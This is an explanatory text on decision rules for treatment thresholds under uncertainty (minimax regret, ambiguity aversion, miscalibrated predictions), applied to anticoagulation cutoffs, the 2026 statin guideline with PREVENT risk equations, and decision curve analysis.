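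Savage also introduced minimax regret, which Manski has done much to promote in medicine. Regret here is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. The decision maker chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose that t is known and p lies somewhere between p₁ and p₂, with t between them. Treating is most regrettable if the risk is really p₁, and the loss is then (B + H)(t − p₁). Withholding treatment is most regrettable if the risk is p₂, and the loss is (B + H)(p₂ − t). The second loss is larger when

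(p₁ + p₂)/2 > t

So a decision maker who follows minimax regret treats when the midpoint of the probability range is above the threshold. For the woman at 2–18%, the midpoint is 10% and her threshold is 5.9%, so she has surgery.

The rules can lead to different decisions for the same patient. The table applies them to men with Riley and colleagues' risk range of 0.1% to 10% and three possible thresholds. The calculation assumes that 0.5% is also the average of the possible risks.

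| Rule | Threshold 3% | Threshold 7% | Threshold 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, using the average of 0.5% | No biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy |
| Levi's rule | Either | Either | No biopsy |
| Maximin, using 10% | Biopsy | Biopsy | No biopsy |
| Minimax regret, using 5.05% | Biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy |

All the rules lead to the same decision for the man at 15% because that decision is robust. For the man at 3%, minimax regret leads to a biopsy although the best estimate of his risk is a sixth of his threshold. The midpoint depends only on the ends of the range, so it would be the same if the estimate were 9%.

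These rules need a range with definite ends. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* (Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola, 2012) proposes info-gap theory as an alternative when nobody can reliably identify the worst case. The theory considers how wrong a best estimate could be before a policy fails to deliver an acceptable result. The preferred policy is the one that tolerates the largest error. This still requires a best estimate and a standard for what is acceptable, which people with different values may set differently.

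### Minimax regret with two ranges

The midpoint rule assumes that the threshold is known. Suppose instead that both the risk and the threshold lie somewhere between 5% and 20%. Treating is most regrettable if the risk is 5% and the threshold is 20%, and withholding is most regrettable if the reverse is true. The gap is 15 percentage points in both cases, but the size of the regret depends on the unit used to measure it.

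A threshold fixes only the ratio of harm to benefit, so the decision maker has to choose what to hold constant while the threshold varies. If the benefit is constant, the regret is the gap between the probability and the threshold t, divided by 1 − t. If the harm is constant, the regret is the same gap divided by t.

| What stays constant | Largest regret from treating | Largest regret from withholding | Choice |
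|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit, set at 1 | 0.15/0.80 = 0.19 | 0.15/0.95 = 0.16 | Withhold |
| The harm, set at 1 | 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 | 0.15/0.05 = 3 | Treat |
| The sum of benefit and harm, set at 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Either |

The same evidence and range of thresholds therefore support opposite decisions, depending on the unit used to measure regret. When the threshold was known, the unit did not matter because changing it multiplied both regrets by the same number.

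Sometimes the facts determine which unit to use. If everyone agrees how much good an operation does and disagrees only about how bad its complications are, it makes sense to hold the benefit constant, and minimax regret favours withholding the operation. If the complications are well understood and the doubt is about how much the operation helps, it makes more sense to hold the harm constant, and minimax regret favours operating. But a panel that knows only that thresholds run from 5% to 20% cannot tell which situation it is in, so it has the same problem as the panel that tried to average Ruth's and Paul's thresholds.

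### A cutoff for predictions that may be miscalibrated

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, apply minimax regret to a whole prediction model. They assume that the threshold is known but that the model's predictions may be wrong by up to a margin α, which one version of their result defines as the maximum calibration error. If the model gives a group of patients a risk of 4% and α is 7 points, the true frequency of disease in that group could be anything from 0% to 11%. They look for the cutoff on predicted risk with the smallest worst-case regret over every population and every model within the margin.

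For most thresholds the answer is to leave the cutoff alone. An error of α in either direction is equally bad, so the cutoff should equal the threshold t as long as t is at least α and at most 1 − α. Near the ends of the scale the errors are lopsided, because a risk cannot be less than 0% or more than 100%. When t is between α/2 and α, the best cutoff is

2t − α

and when t is below α/2, the best cutoff is zero, so everyone has treatment. High thresholds have a mirror-image rule that leads to less treatment.

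The formula follows from the midpoint rule. If the predicted risk v is smaller than the margin α, the true risk lies between 0 and v + α, and the midpoint, (v + α)/2, is above the threshold t when v is above 2t − α. With a threshold of 5% and a margin of 7 points, the cutoff drops to 3%. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% should then be treated, because the midpoint of 0% and 11% is 5.5%. If the margin were 4 points, the cutoff would stay at 5%, and if it were 10 points, everyone would be treated.

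Rothblum and Yona tried this on data from 2,159 people with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. Their model predicted well overall but did not include hypoxia, a lack of oxygen before or at hospital admission. It was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds using it for them was worse than using no model. Adjusting the cutoff to allow for an average error of 20 points effectively removed that harm. The adjustment also helped when the model was trained on only a small dataset.

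However, allowing for a large error lost a lot of net benefit when the model had more training data, because the model was then more accurate than the adjustment allowed for. Adjusting for the maximum calibration error often did worse than no adjustment, even when Rothblum and Yona used the model's actual maximum error, since a large error among a few high-risk patients changed the cutoff for everybody. Whoever sets the cutoff therefore needs a good estimate of the likely error beforehand. The adjusted cutoff also depends on t, so patients with different thresholds need different cutoffs even with the same model and margin.

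### Tuberculosis and treatment by lottery

Manski (2013), in *Diagnostic testing and treatment under ambiguity*, considers a doctor who can treat a patient at once or order a test first. Guidelines are meant to recommend the best care, but he argues that partial knowledge usually makes the best care impossible to identify. The right care then depends on the doctor's objective, knowledge, and decision rule.

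*Tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment under uncertainty* (Cassidy and Manski, 2019) applies this approach to the puzzling trial results for Xpert, a tuberculosis test that the World Health Organization endorsed in 2010. Xpert was faster and more accurate than looking for bacteria under a microscope, yet later trials found that introducing it had no effect on illness or deaths. Cassidy and Manski offer a partial explanation in their Center for Global Development summary, *Managing “Deep” Uncertainty in Global Health*. For some groups of patients, it may be best to treat without testing, even when the better test is available, and a test cannot improve outcomes for patients whose doctors would treat them anyway.

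Doctors in Uganda seem to have behaved like this. In *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017) discuss 90 patients with HIV who started tuberculosis treatment after microscopy had found no bacteria. Fifty had no Xpert test, and 22 started treatment despite a negative Xpert result. Decroo and colleagues estimate that about 17% of such patients with suspected tuberculosis have it.

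Whether those doctors were right depends on the threshold. If the test detects two-thirds of cases in this group and is negative in 99% of people without the disease, a negative result would reduce the probability from 17% to about 6%. That is still above the calculated thresholds of 2 to 3%, so by those thresholds the patient should have treatment whatever the test shows. Under physicians' intuitive thresholds of 20% or higher, a patient at 17% should have treatment only after a positive test. Doctors who disagree about the threshold may therefore also disagree about whether the test is useful.

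For such cases, Cassidy and Manski recommend diversification, in which doctors test and treat a randomly chosen share of patients with the same characteristics. In the ovarian example, the 1,000 women either all have a risk of 2% or all have a risk of 18%. If doctors operate on a share s of them, the regret per woman is 3.3s if the risk is 2% and 10.3(1 − s) if it is 18%. The minimax-regret share is the one that makes the larger of these two regrets as small as possible. This happens when they are equal, at a share of about 76%.

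| Share who have surgery | Regret per woman if the risk is 2% | Regret per woman if the risk is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.3 |
| 76% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 3.3 | 0 |

Diversifying makes a large mistake less likely, and over time it would also show which risk estimate was right, much as a randomised trial would. But a lottery leaves about a quarter of the women without an operation, although their doctors know of no difference between them and the others. If the risk is 18%, these women lose 10.3 points each on average. A health service may accept this in order to learn, but a woman who wants the better option for herself has no obvious reason to enter the lottery. Diversifying would also give women who dread surgery the same chance of an operation as women who dread cancer, unless doctors first asked them about their preferences.

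### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike not knowing a probability, in addition to disliking the risk itself. *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis* measured this in Spanish neurologists by offering them a choice between a 50% chance of winning €400 and an unknown chance of winning the same amount. Someone averse to ambiguity may prefer the known chance even when it is somewhat unfavourable.

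Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, found that doubt about the diagnosis makes people who are averse to ambiguity more inclined to choose treatment, while doubt about the effects of treatment makes them less inclined.

Aversion to ambiguity can shift a patient's threshold because treatment changes how far apart the possible results are. Suppose a woman's risk of ovarian cancer is either 0% or 10%, and she considers them equally likely. Her expected loss is 5 or 6 points with surgery and 0 or 9.5 without it. Surgery has the higher average loss, 5.5 against 4.75, so she should decline it if she is neutral about ambiguity. If she instead gives extra weight to bad possibilities, for instance by squaring each expected loss before averaging, surgery scores 30.5 and no surgery scores 45.1. She then prefers surgery, so her threshold has in effect fallen.

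Rivaroxaban shows the opposite pattern. A patient's risk of another clot is about 7.1% without the drug and could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.8% with it, depending on how well it works. The extra risk of bleeding is uncertain too. Aversion to ambiguity therefore favours going without the drug, because that option involves less doubt. Many decisions involve doubt about both the diagnosis and the treatment, so a panel cannot allow for ambiguity aversion simply by raising or lowering its cutoff.

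Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, add the option of a test. Doubt about the diagnosis lowers both the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold for people who are averse to ambiguity. These people start testing at a lower probability of disease, but they also switch to treating without a test at a lower probability, so it isn't clear whether they test more overall. Sevim and Felder also mention evidence that many people are averse to ambiguity about likely events but attracted to it about unlikely ones. If that holds for health, the effect might be reversed for the small risks that matter most in screening and prevention.

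### The expected-utility reply

Defenders of expected utility argue that a person who follows one of these rules is using weights anyway. With a known threshold, minimax regret leads to the same choice as weighting each end of the range by one half. Maximin leads to the same choice as being certain of the worst case. Few doctors would endorse either set of weights for the man whose best estimate is 0.5% and whose range is 0.1% to 10%. If better weights exist, such as the spread of his bootstrap risks, ignoring them is hard to justify.

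The ends of a range can also be arbitrary. Riley and colleagues use 95% ranges, but nothing in medicine requires that figure. If the younger man's range were narrower and ended at 5%, its midpoint would be about 2.6%, and minimax regret would no longer lead to a biopsy at a threshold of 3%, even though the average of his possible risks would not change.

Another awkward property of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the decision. Suppose a woman's risk of ovarian cancer is either 2% or 11%. The table uses the same harms as before and adds a made-up third option.

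| Option | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 11% | Largest regret without the third option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5.2 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| No surgery | 1.9 | 10.45 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| Third option | 0.5 | 15 | – | 8.9 |

She should have surgery when there are only two options, but adding the third means she should not, even though she rejects the third option itself. A person who maximises expected utility never changes her mind in this way.

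Critics of weighting argue that, in the study with 100 missing patients, any distribution over the range of 9% to 19% would be invented, and a decision based on it could be badly wrong. Manski recommends minimax regret because it seeks a decision close to the best one wherever the truth lies. But an analyst who avoids choosing weights still has to choose a rule, and that choice may be no less arbitrary. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that minimising regret, maximin and averaging will in general lead to different decisions, even as the sample grows, when the data cannot determine the relevant utilities.

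The expected-utility reply is therefore strongest when there is real information about where in the range a patient's risk lies. It is much weaker for the range of thresholds, because averaging them raises the problem of Ruth's and Paul's units and because a doctor can usually ask the patient.

Theorists disagree about whether a doctor should go along with a patient's aversion to ambiguity. Some consider the aversion a bias, while others think it reasonable to be cautious about probabilities chosen almost arbitrarily. Sevim and Felder report the economist Marc Fleurbaey's argument that people who write guidelines or decide what insurance covers should not let their own anxiety about uncertainty affect their recommendations. Sevim and Felder think a doctor may depart from expected utility for a patient who dislikes ambiguity, as long as the decision affects only the two of them, but should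 ignore that dislike if public insurance has to pay.

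## Two cutoffs that moved: anticoagulants and statins

Many people take an anticoagulant or a statin because their calculated risk is above a guideline's cutoff. For anticoagulants, changing the estimated risk of stroke moved the best cutoff even with every harm and value held fixed. For statins, new risk equations moved the cutoff, and judgements about how bad a side effect or a daily pill is also move it.

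### One stroke score, four sets of stroke rates

In atrial fibrillation, clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Anticoagulants prevent most of the resulting strokes but cause bleeding, which is often fatal inside the skull. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of stroke with the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and two points for a previous stroke or an age of 75 or more. A man of 70 with high blood pressure scores 2. In 2018, American and European guidelines recommended an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more, according to The Hospitalist's *Risk score is not “one size fits all”*.

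A cutoff score of 2 makes sense only if doctors know the stroke rate among patients with that score. Shah, Eckman and colleagues explain in *Net Benefit of Anticoagulation in Atrial Fibrillation Changes Markedly* (2017) that the American recommendation relied on the SPORTIF trials, in which patients with a score of 2 had a 2.2% yearly risk of stroke. In ATRIA, a larger American study of ordinary patients, the yearly risk at the same scores was on average about 2 percentage points lower.

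Sachin Shah and colleagues then measured the effect of such differences in *Effect of Variation in Published Stroke Rates on the Net Clinical Benefit* (2018). They used a Markov model, which moves simulated patients between health states over time and adds up their QALYs. For each of 33,434 members of a Californian health plan with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, they compared warfarin with no anticoagulant four times, using stroke rates from a different published source each time. The table gives the results, with further figures from ACP Internist's *Benefit of anticoagulation for stroke prevention may vary in patients with afib*.

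| Source of stroke rates | Best cutoff | QALYs gained at the best cutoff | QALYs gained at a cutoff of 2 | Patients scoring 2 or more who would not benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRIA | 3 | 7,355 | 6,290 | 60% |
| Swedish cohort | 2 | 16,710 | 16,710 | 17% |
| SPORTIF | 1 | 17,740 | 13,230 | 20% |
| Danish national registry | 0 | 34,770 | 24,110 | 3% |

A best cutoff of 0 means treating everyone with atrial fibrillation. The guidelines recommended treating the 27,179 patients who scored 2 or more. If the ATRIA rates are right, warfarin would not benefit 16,182 of them, and a cutoff of 2 loses 1,065 QALYs compared with a cutoff of 3. If the Danish rates are right, nearly all of them benefit, and the cutoff of 2 loses 10,660 QALYs by leaving out the 6,255 patients with lower scores.

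The Swedish and SPORTIF stroke rates also differ in more than their overall level. Patients scoring 2 or more gain more with the Swedish rates, yet the SPORTIF rates give the lower cutoff. This is probably because stroke rates rise less steeply with the score in SPORTIF, so low scorers have a higher risk there than in Sweden and high scorers have a lower one. If so, multiplying every rate by a single correction factor would not reconcile the two sources.

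All four runs used the same bleeding risks and outcome weights, so the patients' thresholds, measured as a yearly risk of stroke, did not change. Only the stroke risk assigned to each score changed, and the best score for starting treatment moved from 3 to 0. Uncertainty about risk can therefore be enough to prevent a single cutoff from being robust, even if every patient has the same values.

### Why the stroke rates differ

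Some of the variation comes from how researchers count strokes. Crawford (2017), in *Uncertainties in Assessing Stroke Risk in Atrial Fibrillation*, comments on an analysis of 34 studies of patients not taking anticoagulants. Stroke rates at the same score varied considerably, and at scores of 2 or less they were low enough to cast doubt on treatment.

*Stroke and thromboembolic event rates in atrial fibrillation*, a Danish study, shows how much the measured rate depends on the method, even within one country. Patients at the American treatment cutoff had 1.97 strokes or other clots per 100 patient-years, or 1.57 when the researchers counted only events that doctors had recorded as the main diagnosis. Rates for scores of 0 to 2 also fell when the researchers selected patients by what happened to them later, such as whether they ever started an anticoagulant. Doctors often prescribe one after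 a stroke, so excluding everyone who later took the drug also excludes many of the strokes.

The model also adds uncertainty. The 2017 and 2018 versions used much the same patients and the same ATRIA rates, but the estimated gain from treating everyone with a score of 2 or more was 966 QALYs in the first and 6,290 in the second. With SPORTIF rates, the estimates were close, at 12,716 and 13,230. At the low ATRIA rates, the benefit from preventing strokes is only slightly larger than the harm from causing bleeds, so a small change in the model can change the net gain several-fold.

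### Newer drugs and current guidelines

Warfarin was the main drug in the model, but many patients now take newer anticoagulants such as rivaroxaban. These cause less bleeding inside the skull, so the treatment threshold is lower. When Shah and colleagues repeated their analysis for the newer drugs, the best cutoffs fell but still varied widely with the source of the stroke rates.

The 2023 American guideline recommends an anticoagulant when the estimated risk of stroke or another clot is at least 2% a year, which it equates with a score of 2 in men and 3 in women, and considers one reasonable at 1 to 2%. The 2024 European guideline, which dropped the point for female sex, recommends treatment at a score of 2 and advises doctors to consider it at 1. The American cutoff is closer to the threshold formula because it is stated as a risk, and the optional range allows for some uncertainty. But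 a doctor still has to convert a score into a percentage, and the four sources give different percentages for the same score.

The score also leaves out things that affect risk. According to the review *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*, the benefit of treatment depends partly on how much of the time a patient's heart is in atrial fibrillation, but a patient with brief episodes and one whose heartbeat is always irregular can have the same score. In an editorial on the 2018 study, Jennifer Wright and Craig January called the cutoff a starting point for a more tailored assessment. They didn't discuss how patients weigh strokes against bleeds. Differences in those preferences would make the best cutoff vary more, even if everyone agreed on the stroke rates.

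### Statins: new equations and new cutoffs

Statins lower LDL cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The dispute about cutoffs concerns people who have had neither. In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended a statin for people whose ten-year risk was at least 7.5%, as estimated by a set of formulas called the pooled cohort equations. The 2018 guideline kept 7.5% for its main recommendation and made a statin optional for people with a risk of 5 to 7.5%.

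The equations tended to predict too many heart attacks and strokes. PREVENT, from the American Heart Association, replaced them. It covers ages 30 to 79, takes kidney function into account and no longer uses race. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, a short version of the new American guideline, states that PREVENT's risk estimates are 40 to 50% lower than those from the old equations for the same person. The two sets of equations separate higher-risk from lower-risk people about equally well, so the change mainly affects the size of the estimated risks, which is what a cutoff depends on.

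The *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) adopted PREVENT in March 2026 and lowered the cutoffs at the same time. The last column follows Khan and Eaton's summary in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

| Risk band | 2018, old equations | 2026, PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable at ages 30–59 if LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL or 30-year risk is at least 10% |
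| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after discussing it with the patient |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin, at least at moderate intensity |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

If the decision is still uncertain for someone at borderline or intermediate risk, the guideline recommends a scan that measures calcium in the arteries of the heart. The scan narrows the range of the patient's risk, and the guideline leaves the rest of the decision to the patient's preference. A patient with a calcium score of zero who would rather avoid a statin, and who has no condition such as diabetes that raises the risk, can reasonably put off treatment and have another scan in three to seven years.

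### Where the 3%, 5% and 10% come from

Guideline Central gives three reasons for the new cutoffs. PREVENT gives lower risk estimates than the old equations, a 3% cutoff on PREVENT selects about as many adults for a possible statin as a 5% cutoff did before, and trials found a net benefit at ten-year risks of about 3% and above.

Two of these reasons only carry the old cutoffs over to the new scale. Reducing the old figures by 40 to 50% turns 5% into 2.5–3%, 7.5% into 3.75–4.5%, and 20% into 10–12%. The new cutoffs of 3% and 10% are therefore close to the old 5% and 20%, while the new 5% is slightly stricter than the old 7.5%. Keeping the number of patients steady avoids disruption, but it isn't evidence that the earlier number was right.

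The third reason is a threshold calculation. According to Guideline Central, high-intensity statins prevent 45% of heart attacks and strokes and cause one extra case of diabetes for every 33 people who take them for ten years, or 3.0%. They prevent more heart attacks and strokes than they cause cases of diabetes when a person's ten-year risk exceeds about 7% (3.0% ÷ 0.45 = 6.7%). For moderate-intensity statins, the threshold is about 3%.

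This is the formula from the rivaroxaban example, M = w·h/E, with the weight w set at 1. That weight assumes a new case of diabetes is as bad as a heart attack or a stroke, and the calculation counts no other harm. Someone who considers diabetes half as bad has a threshold of 1.5% for a moderate-intensity statin and 3.4% for a high-intensity one. Counting muscle pain or the nuisance of a daily pill would raise these thresholds.

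The benefit is small when risk is near 3%. HCPLive (2025) reports an analysis by Khan and colleagues in which fewer than two in 100 people with a risk of 3 to 5% avoided an event over ten years by taking a statin. They still thought wider eligibility might do the most to prevent heart disease, because statins are safe and cost-effective. According to EBSCO, the lower cutoffs rest mainly on one large meta-analysis, with no new trials.

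### Whose risk PREVENT estimates

The threshold formula needs a person's risk without treatment. But researchers build and test risk models on patient records, and many of those patients start taking statins during follow-up, which lowers the number of heart attacks in the data. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) tested both sets of equations on 193,885 adults in one American health system, followed for ten years. The table shows how many people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event in groups with the same predicted risk.

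| Predicted ten-year risk | Observed, predictions from the old equations, everyone | Observed, predictions from PREVENT, everyone | Observed, predictions from PREVENT, people who took no statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7.5% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 13.5% |

PREVENT was clearly better calibrated than the old equations for the whole group, but among people who took no statin it predicted too few events, and the old equations were closer. If this is right, someone with a PREVENT risk of 6% who is deciding whether to start a statin may have a true risk of about 8%.

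However, this comparison may also be biased because it sorts people by what they did later. Someone who has a heart attack in the first year has had little time to start a statin beforehand, so early heart attacks may be overrepresented in the group without statins and make its risk look too high. The untreated risk probably lies between the values in the two PREVENT columns.

### Counting the people on each side

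In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people the changes affect. They used national health survey data from 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79, representing 180.2 million Americans, and counted everyone who already took a statin or qualified for one.

With PREVENT and the old cutoff of 7.5%, the number of people who qualify falls by 10.4 million. Lowering the cutoff to 5% restores 7.4 million of them, for a net loss of 3.0 million without any change in these people's health. Among adults aged 40 to 75, 5.3 million fewer qualify, while 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79 are newly included because the 2018 guideline made no risk-based recommendations for people over 75. The number of men who qualify falls by 3.5 million and the number of women rises by 0.6 million. Black adults have the largest proportional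 loss, probably because the old equations gave them a higher risk based on race.

By contrast, the number of people for whom a statin is at least reasonable rises from 86.2 million under the 2018 guideline to 107.0 million under the new one. This increase of 20.8 million compares the optional criteria of both guidelines, so it should not be added to the loss of 3.0 million. The main cause is the new rule about 30-year risk, which most people aged 40 to 59 meet.

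A statin is optional for 32.5 million people under the new guideline, up from 8.7 million under the 2018 one. These figures are the wider totals minus the firm recommendations. Whether people in this group are treated depends on a conversation with their doctor, or on which criteria their hospital follows. Diao and colleagues note that health systems have not settled on one set of criteria.

A study by Sayed, Peterson and Navar in the cardiology journal *JACC* put the increase higher, at nearly 25 million, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*. They counted only adults without cardiovascular disease who were not already on treatment, and found that the share eligible rose from 26% to 41%. Diao and colleagues found a rise from 48% to 59% of all adults aged 30 to 79. Leaving out people on treatment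 explains the lower percentages but not the extra four million, because Diao and colleagues count current statin users under both guidelines, so those people don't affect the increase.

The survey years are a more likely cause. The *JACC* study used surveys from 2011 to 2020, while Diao and colleagues used surveys up to 2023. The American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026) reports a third estimate of 21.5 million, based on surveys from 2017 to 2023, which is close to Diao and colleagues' figure. Diao and colleagues also counted people with no LDL measurement as not meeting the new LDL rule, which may lower their estimate a little.

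The same kind of people become newly eligible in all three estimates. According to Patient Care Online (2026), most of them have a ten-year risk below 3%. They qualify through a 30-year forecast, and Diao and colleagues point out that the survey has no 30-year outcomes to check it against. So the largest expansion in eligibility since 2013 depends on the probability that is hardest to verify. Defenders of the rule reply that arterial damage builds up over decades, so a ten-year risk understates what a 40-year-old stands to gain from treatment.

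### The burden of a daily pill

In 2015, Ankur Pandya and colleagues asked which cutoff would give good value for money under the old equations, and Pandya describes the results in an interview, *Putting More People On Statins Would Be Cost Effective*. The 7.5% cutoff cost $37,000 per QALY gained. The best cutoff is 4% if society will pay up to $100,000 per QALY, and 3% if it will pay up to $150,000. A 3% cutoff would put 67% of adults aged 40 to 75 on a statin.

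The result depended heavily on how much people mind taking a pill every day. For people who don't mind, a cutoff as low as 3% was cost-effective. For people who would lose 0.009 QALYs a year from the nuisance, equal to about three days of perfect health, the best cutoff could be as high as 15%, and 39% of adults would qualify. These cutoffs are based on the old risk equations. On the PREVENT scale, they would range from roughly 1.5–2% to 7.5–9%.

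Such a small burden matters because everyone who takes the pill bears it, while only a few avoid a heart attack or stroke. Suppose that avoiding one is worth 2 QALYs and that a statin prevents a third of them. A burden of 0.009 QALYs a year adds up to 0.09 over ten years. Ignoring side effects and costs, the statin is worth taking when the ten-year risk times 2/3 exceeds 0.09, that is, when the risk is above 13.5%. With a burden of 0.002 a year, about 18 hours, the threshold is 3%.

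A British model published later, *Lifetime effects and cost-effectiveness of standard and higher-intensity statin therapy*, showed the same sensitivity. A burden of 0.002 a year substantially reduced the benefit for younger people with low risk and low cholesterol but made little difference for everyone else.

Researchers disagree on the size of the burden. Thompson, Youn and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of taking medicines for primary prevention*, measured it with online surveys in which people compared a daily pill with a single pill that caused no inconvenience. *Cost-Effectiveness of Polygenic Risk Score–Guided Statin Therapy for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, a 2026 model for Singapore, found average burdens of 0.006 to 0.010 a year in the literature and used the highest. With the made-up values above, those averages give thresholds of 9 to 15%. Yet Pandya says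 that most patients do not mind a daily pill. The average burden can be that high even if most patients do not mind, provided a minority minds a great deal. A cutoff based on the average burden would then suit neither group.

### Counting more of the harms

A model published in December 2018 by Henock Yebyo and colleagues included more side effects than the guideline's calculation does. I.M. Matters' *Statins may be significantly overprescribed for primary prevention, computer model suggests* (2018) reports that statins did more good than harm only above a ten-year risk of 14% for men aged 40 to 44 and 21% for men aged 70 to 75. For women in the same age groups, the cutoffs were 17% and 22%. American guidelines at the time recommended statins from a ten-year risk of 7.5%.

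Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues (2020), in *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention*, explain the method and extend it to 186 countries. The model calculates how many cardiovascular events a statin prevents among 10,000 people over ten years, and how many extra cases of each harm it causes. The harms include diabetes, muscle damage, liver and kidney problems, cataracts, bleeding in the brain and nausea. The model then multiplies each number by a weight between 0 and 1, based on a survey that asked people in Switzerland and Ethiopia which outcomes they most want to avoid. The cutoffs rise with age because the harms become more common. Some Pacific island countries with high rates of diabetes have cutoffs of 25 to 36%.

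Two modelling choices raise the cutoffs. First, some of the harm estimates combine trials with observational studies, in which people who take statins may differ from those who don't. With trial data alone, the typical cutoffs drop to between 11 and 15% for men and between 15 and 18% for women. Second, the model repeats the calculation 100,000 times with slightly different inputs and sets the cutoff where a statin does more good than harm in 60% of the repetitions. Yebyo and colleagues chose 60% to ensure a worthwhile benefit, since benefits and harms are equal on average at 50%. But a patient who decides by the average gain should take the drug as soon as that gain is positive, so the 60% rule withholds statins from some people who could expect to benefit.

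Even with trial data alone, the cutoffs are at least twice the 5% at which the new American guideline recommends a statin. Most of that gap comes from which harms each group of researchers counted, how common they thought those harms were and how heavily they weighed them, rather than from anyone's risk of a heart attack.

Judgements about when statins are worthwhile can differ widely, as they do for people with HIV. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV* found that the benefits exceeded the harms on average only above a ten-year risk of 13.8%, and that this figure varied with each person's risk of side effects and how they valued the outcomes. The 2026 guideline recommends at least a moderate-intensity statin for people with HIV aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk.

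### One man under both guidelines

Suppose a 52-year-old man's ten-year risk is 8% under the old equations and 4.5% under PREVENT. The 2018 guideline recommended a statin for him, and the 2026 guideline makes it optional. The study of people without statins suggests his untreated risk could be anywhere between the two.

The choice of equation matters only if his threshold for a moderate-intensity statin is between 4.5% and 8%. If he considers diabetes as bad as a heart attack and minds nothing else about the drug, his threshold is about 3%, and he should take it whichever equation is right. If the daily pill bothers him as much as losing 0.009 QALYs a year, his threshold is about 13.5%, and he should decline it.

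## Judging a prediction tool across a range of thresholds

A hospital has to decide whether to use a prediction tool before it knows the thresholds of its future patients. A tool that helps people who would accept treatment at a 5% risk may be useless to people who would want treatment only at 20%, and testing the tool at one cutoff doesn't show its value to the other group. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed testing a tool at every threshold that a reasonable patient might have, a method they called decision curve analysis. By 2023, according to Vickers and colleagues, close to 2,000 papers a year mentioned the method in their abstracts.

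### Net benefit

Suppose a doctor uses a tool on n people and treats everyone whose predicted risk is at or above a threshold t. Some of those treated have the disease (true positives, TP) and the others do not (false positives, FP). Each true positive gains B and each false positive loses H, so the total gain over treating no one is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by the number of people gives the net benefit per person:

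NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Because H/B equals the odds t/(1 − t) at the threshold, the analyst can use the odds and needs no separate figures for benefit and harm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation with that of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert the spending into dollars to find the profit, and the analyst uses the odds to convert needless treatments into an equivalent number of cases found.

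In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. With a 5% cutoff, a prediction tool flags 90 of the sick patients and 360 of the healthy ones. With a 20% cutoff, it flags 60 of the sick and 90 of the healthy. At a 5% threshold the odds are 1 to 19, so the tool's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.360/19 = 0.071. At a 20% threshold the odds are 1 to 4, so its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.090/4 = 0.0375. Treating everyone would catch all 100 cases but treat 900 healthy patients needlessly.

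| Strategy | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.053 | −0.125 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |
| Treat according to the tool | 0.071 | 0.0375 |

A net benefit of 0.071 is equivalent to finding and treating 71 sick people in every 1,000 without treating anyone needlessly. For people with a 5% threshold, the tool's net benefit is 0.018 higher than that of treating everyone. Multiplying that difference by 19 gives the net number of needless treatments avoided, about 350 per 1,000 people. The tool spares 540 healthy people from treatment, but it also misses 10 cases, and at this threshold each missed case counts as much as 19 needless treatments.

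### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each strategy. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone starts at the prevalence of the disease and falls, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 10% in the example. The reader chooses a threshold and sees which line is highest there.

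Vickers and colleagues suggest thinking of the graph's horizontal axis as preference. In their example of prostate biopsy, a man with school-age children who dreads missing a cancer belongs near the left end, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures belongs further right. They stop the graph at 20% because they consider it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

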